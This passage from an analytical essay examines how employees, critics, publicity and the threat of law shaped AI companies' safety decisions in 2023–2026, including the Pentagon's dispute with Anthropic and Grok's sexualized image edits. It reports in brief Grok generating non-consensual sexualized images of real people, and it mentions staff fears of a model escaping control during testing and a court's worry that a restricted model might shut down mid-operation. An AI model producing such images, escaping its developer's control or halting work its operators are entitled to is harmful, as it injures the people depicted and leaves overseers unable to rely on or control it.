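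It is also unclear how much the resignation caused. Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, and a plan this detailed may have been in preparation before Coxon left. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives more prominence to the political explanation. Elections were 51 days away, members of Congress had discovered that voters liked the idea of a crackdown, and volunteering for limits might be the industry's only way to influence them. Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day, although neither employed Coxon.

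Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale was already slipping toward the following year, so the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it appears.

### What staff feared in November

By late November, the concern had shifted from future models to existing ones. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

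"Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. The staff were also divided about what to do. Keeping a powerful model for internal use would prevent customers from misusing it. But it would not protect anyone if the model escaped during testing, and the company could still use it to build a stronger one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

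Anthropic also said in its reply that it had delayed pretraining a model to allow for more security work. So the article can't have caused the training delay, which Amodei announced six days later, but the staff concerns behind the article might have. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models, announced the same day, fits those concerns more closely because many of the staff were worried about release. Nobody outside the company can tell whether executives gave in to their researchers or reached the same conclusion from the same test results.

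### A bill that Anthropic agreed to rewrite

Researchers and advocates outside a company can damage its standing with the people it wants to hire and the lawmakers it wants to persuade, even though they can't resign from it. On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

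Safety advocates said it was worse than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that it would make a model much harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price.

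Within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic has kept that promise so far. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Anthropic gave up little by changing the wording of a proposal that was far from becoming law. The promised rewrite also didn't address Hashim's two main objections, which were about blocking models and certifying evaluators. Still, the episode shows that outside critics can get a quick response from a company that wants their approval, particularly when they can point to a specific clause.

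### Strongest lever, or only what management can afford?

The table compares the cases. Only the first comes close to unanimity.

| Case | Cost to the company | Unity | Publicity | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return, 2023 | Low, except to the directors | About nine-tenths of staff | Very high | Full success in five days | Altman still runs OpenAI |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Small contract, larger ones possible | Under 5 percent signed | High | Contract lapsed, weapons pledge | Pledge dropped in 2025 |
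| Microsoft headsets, 2019 | $479 million contract | Hundreds signed | Moderate | Refused | None |
| OpenAI exit terms, 2024 | Very low | A few former staff | High | Terms dropped within a week | No sign of a return |
| OpenAI safety computing, 2024 | High | One team | High | Team dissolved | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | None directly | Over 1,300, including executives | High | Companies endorsed it | Depends on governments |
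| Anthropic's leaked bill, 2026 | Low | Outside advocates | Moderate | Promise to rewrite one part | Amodei reaffirmed it in November |

People who think staff have the most influence can point out that OpenAI's employees forced their board to back down within days, while more than 1,000 advertisers won little change from Facebook in a month. AI developers can replace customers, and controlling founders can ignore shareholders, but nobody can train a frontier model without researchers. According to Amodei, rivals copied practices that recruits praised, which suggests that companies respond to even a small risk of losing talent. Staff are also best placed to notice if a company breaks a promise.

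The opposing view, that staff win only what management can easily give up, fits the table well. The successes required little from management or suited people who already had power, and the two requests that required a large sacrifice failed. Publicity doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI's exit terms and its treatment of the safety team were both widely reported in the same weeks. How long a concession lasts follows a similar pattern. OpenAI had no reason to restore its old exit terms, whereas Google had to give up more every year to keep its weapons pledge.

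I think the second view describes the past better but underestimates what staff could do, because staff can change what management can afford. The developer in the earlier invented example would have paused alone for six months only if the threatened losses exceeded $430 million. Losing half of its best researchers could easily cost more than that. Unions gave workers this kind of collective strength in the OSHA study.

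Researchers would need to agree on a specific demand and have another employer to go to. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had a simple demand and an offer of jobs from Microsoft. Researchers who want to stop the training of new models can't count on a similar offer from a rival that is also training them, so a joint threat to quit by staff at several companies would be more credible than one by staff at a single company. The 2026 letter shows that researchers can organize across companies, but not that they would risk their jobs or shares.

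Researchers' bargaining power may also decline. The signatories worried about AI taking over AI research, and a company that can automate much of that work will depend less on the people who now do it. If so, researchers who intend to insist on restraint have more leverage now than they will after the work is automated.

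## How much of the effect comes from the threat of law?

The threat of law probably explains much of the larger concessions technology companies have made, because most of them came when lawsuits, investigations or new statutes were close. Its share of the effect is hard to measure exactly because bad publicity and official action often came within days of each other. Laws that took effect in 2026 have made developers publish fuller safety frameworks, but they haven't stopped developers from weakening their promises to pause. Officials can also use such threats against safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

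### Giving up a little to avoid a law

Governments were involved in many successful appeals to companies. Companies in the 33/50 program got fewer inspections, the White House presented its voluntary commitments as a step toward regulation, and OpenAI's nonprofit kept control after two attorneys general took an interest. If companies give way mainly because they fear something worse, we would expect them to offer the smallest concession that makes a law seem unnecessary.

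Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether small concessions reduce the demand for laws. They ran experiments with voters, government officials and environmental activists recruited with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. They first asked people how much they supported strict environmental rules, such as government bans, and then examined how people responded to voluntary programs in which companies limited their own conduct (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019).

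Fairly modest programs reduced support for stricter regulation among voters, activists and officials. The result is more surprising for activists and officials, who might have been expected to see through the tactic. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, presumably because there were then no holdouts for a law to deal with.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted, which may differ from what they would do in a real campaign. An activist group with paid staff and a bill before a legislature might be harder to satisfy than a survey respondent. The tactic can also fail. Stanford's account gives the example of JUUL, an e-cigarette company that limited sales of its sweet and fruity flavors to prevent stronger regulation. Little more than a year after JUUL pulled most of those flavors from shops, American regulators still acted against nearly all flavored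 cartridges, except menthol.

When the tactic works, a concession can be a success for the campaign and a loss for its cause. Suppose that a law would prevent L units of harm, a voluntary concession would prevent v, and the law would replace the concession if it passed. Let q be the chance of the law without the concession and r the chance with it. The concession reduces expected harm only if

rL + (1 − r)v > qL

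The table uses invented figures, with L = 80 and v = 20.

| Situation | Chance of a law without the concession | Chance with it | Harm prevented without it | Harm prevented with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law is likely, and the concession weakens support for it | 50% | 20% | 40 | 32 |
| A law is unlikely, and the concession ends any chance of it | 10% | 0% | 8 | 20 |
| A law is unlikely, but the concession shows that it is practical | 10% | 30% | 8 | 38 |

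In the first row, campaigners who accept the concession can announce a victory, although they would do more good on average by holding out. With these figures, they should accept a concession of this size if the chance of a law is below 25 percent, even if accepting it makes a law impossible.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies that face both boycotts and possible regulation. Without an active regulator, companies in the model regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits activists and hurts the companies. When a regulator is active, they do so to prevent regulation, and the companies gain while activists lose. Self-regulation saves the government some administrative costs in the model, but it also causes delays.

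Both the model and the invented figures assume that campaigners know roughly how likely a law is. They often don't, and a concession today has some advantage over a law that may never pass. Campaigners can also accept the concession and keep lobbying, although the experiments suggest that they may find fewer people willing to help.

### Chatbots and teenagers

Changes to chatbots for minors are a useful test, because journalists, bereaved parents and officials all pressed for them, and the dates are public.

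| Company | Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024 | A mother sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide | New safety features within a day |
| Meta | August 14, 2025 | Reuters exposed rules that allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children | Meta had deleted the passages when Reuters asked about them |
| Meta | August 25–29, 2025 | 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies | Temporary limits on chats with teenagers about romance, self-harm and eating disorders |
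| OpenAI | August 26, 2025 | Parents sued over their 16-year-old son's suicide | A promise of parental controls the same day |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Two attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee asked questions | A plan to estimate users' ages, then the launch of parental controls |
| Character.AI | October 2025 | California passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators proposed banning them for minors | A ban on open-ended chats for under-18s |
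| Meta | January 2026 | A child safety trial in New Mexico was ten days away | A suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters |

Meta's first change is the best evidence here that publicity alone can change a firm's behavior. Meta deleted the passages because a journalist had asked about them, before any senator had opened an inquiry. It gave up very little, since hardly anyone would defend the rules and deleting them didn't remove a product. Meta's lawyers may also have foreseen the official reaction, but nobody in government had yet threatened anything over the document.

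OpenAI's case is harder to interpret because the lawsuit that preceded its promise of parental controls was both a claim for damages and a news story. The lawsuit included distressing extracts from the boy's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI made its promise before the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to it in September, so their letter can't have caused the promise, but it may have made OpenAI deliver sooner. Both officials were still deciding whether to let the company restructure, which gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to satisfy them.

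Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, accepted the most costly restraint of the three. It told minors that from November 25, 2025, they could no longer have the open-ended conversations that were its main product. The company said that fewer than a tenth of its users had identified themselves as minors, but they were probably among its most enthusiastic users. California's new law required companies to tell people they were talking to a machine, have a plan for responding to suicidal users, and take extra precautions with children, but it didn't require a ban.

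Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal ban the day before Character.AI announced its own. The company must have been preparing its decision for longer than a day, so the bill probably didn't prompt it. But by then Character.AI had faced lawsuits for a year, a federal inquiry for seven weeks and growing interest from lawmakers, any of which could have persuaded it that a legal ban was coming. The company had responded to the first lawsuit with warnings and filters, and announced the ban only after another year of pressure.

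Across the three companies, the more costly changes came later, when the legal danger was greater. This fits the theory that the threat of law caused most of the change. But evidence of harm was also accumulating, and a company that finds that filters don't work might move to a ban without any legal threat. We can't separate these explanations because no similar chatbot company had the scandal without the lawsuits.

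The changes have continued since. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Public scandal and official pressure had again arrived together earlier that year. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, journalists revealed that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before without telling the police, and Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain.

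### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Elon Musk at first treated some of the images as a joke. X responded to complaints mainly by threatening users who made illegal material.

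Officials reacted within about a week. On January 2, 2026, India's government gave X 72 hours to act, and French ministers reported the images to prosecutors. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission demanded information soon afterward. On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, though people could still make the images for free in the separate Grok app. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation. Hours later, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

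X therefore changed little while it faced only complaints, somewhat more after officials made demands, and most after two countries blocked the product. The case isn't a fair test of publicity, because officials intervened too quickly for anyone to tell what another month of criticism would have achieved, and because formal investigations generated much of the later publicity.

On January 14, X also announced that it had stopped people from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. The bad publicity was worldwide, so it can't explain why this limit depended on the user's location. The ban on editing photographs applied everywhere, including in places with no such law. X might have adopted that ban because it worried about its reputation, found a single rule simpler, or feared new laws.

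The restrictions were also incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok's public account had mostly stopped producing such images, but its chatbot often still made them, even when told that the people in the photographs had not consented. Regulators and journalists could easily see the public account, but only the user could see a private chat.

### When promises become duties

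Governments have now turned part of the voluntary safety frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is formally voluntary, but signing it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

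| | What it requires of a framework | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reporting of serious incidents | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Write it, give it to the EU's AI Office, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Published in July 2025; the AI Act let the Commission impose fines from August 2026 |

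Developers published more as the deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are much less exposed to American and European regulators, still had none. The Chinese companies are a poor control group because they differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if the deadlines mattered.

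Mistral, a French company, is a partial exception. It signed the EU code but had published no framework when the institute finished collecting evidence. The code mainly requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office, so a signatory can comply without publishing much. Campaigners who rely on published documents may therefore learn less about a company that follows the EU code than about one that follows California's law.

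The new frameworks are also weaker than their length suggests. Besides the missing numerical thresholds, the institute's reviewers complained that some lacked independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. In the same period, four of the five companies weakened or abandoned their promises to pause on their own. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The companies could publish new frameworks and still weaken their promises because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but leaves it largely free to decide what to promise in it.

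SB 53 makes it harder for a company to revise its framework quietly, because it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. The European code requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office. But Zhu points out that neither the law nor the code requires a company to list every change.

Anthropic now has a separate document for legal purposes, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic lists the changes in each. However, Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the site where it publishes the framework, so readers can't check the list against the originals.

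Vague promises can be hard to enforce even when they are legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't meant for a model like this one. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have ignored the complaint without legal risk. But when a company writes the rule and then interprets it, a regulator may struggle to prove a violation.

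The history of these laws gives some support to the worry about small concessions. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act also contained such a prohibition when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to SB 53. Both states eventually required roughly what the leading developers already did.

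The voluntary frameworks may have made this milder kind of law look sufficient. But companies and investors also lobbied hard against the prohibitions, which alone could explain the result. Because the frameworks gave lawmakers something to build on, they may have helped the laws pass while limiting what those laws required, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

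So far, officials have mostly pushed companies toward more caution, but in 2026 the US Defense Department pushed Anthropic toward less. The main facts are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contracts always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

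In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

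On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage the military. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to it.

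Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and Sam Altman said the agreement included similar limits.

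Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a backdoor. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, which left only the claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin struck down Trump's ban, the order to contractors and one of the two designations. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

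On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. It rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead of using a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks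 the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though that is a fairly small basis for a forecast.

The Pentagon's pressure partly worked. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, and it kept the two it considered most important after the threats became public. Keeping them was expensive, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Other developers can also see from the case that the government may punish a safeguard it dislikes, and Judge Lin found that the government's actions had discouraged people from speaking.

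Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction, criticizing it for "questionable military engagements" and recommending stronger safeguards on military use. Like Facebook in 2020, Anthropic couldn't satisfy both sides. Anyone who hopes the threat of law will make AI developers more careful therefore has to consider who will be able to make it. In August 2026 Anthropic faced both a California law requiring it to follow its safety framework and a federal blacklist for insisting on limits to how the military used its model.

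### Publicity with no law in prospect

Some companies have responded to publicity when no law was imminent. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii improved their facial analysis software within about six months of the Gender Shades audit, although no law set a standard for its accuracy. Software vendors meet most of Project Zero's deadlines without any legal duty. Meta deleted its rules on romantic chats with children when a reporter asked about them. These responses suggest that companies don't act only to prevent regulation.

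Companies might fix small problems so that officials won't notice them, since regulation is always possible. That may be true of Meta, but it is hard to disprove because almost any scandal might eventually lead to a law. It is a less convincing explanation for security fixes, because Project Zero's main threat is that attackers will learn about the flaw, and that threat would work just as well if no government were interested.

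The stronger objection is that these changes required little sacrifice. The facial analysis companies got a better product, and Meta removed a few paragraphs from an internal document. When a change meant removing a popular product, as at Character.AI, or limiting what paying users could do, as at X, companies went further after officials became involved. Publicity without a legal threat has therefore often led to changes that were easy for companies to make, but there are few examples of it leading to changes that required a large sacrifice.

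Moral suasion's influence on expensive changes is still hard to rule out, because officials often act on what the public is angry about. Judges and regulators are rarely the first to discover a problem. The 44 attorneys general would have had less reason to write without the reporting on Meta's internal rules, and Ofcom would have had nothing to investigate if the images had not circulated on X. Without publicity, the official pressure might not have come either, so crediting law alone would be a mistake even where companies responded only to law.

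Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can also accept a large loss when the government threatens it for being too careful. Fear of regulation can't explain that decision. Public support may have made it easier, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side and many consumers downloaded Claude in the days after the ban. But Anthropic had insisted on the two limits for months before most people had heard of them. So the refusal is good evidence that leaders' convictions can matter, but much weaker evidence that publicity can create those convictions.
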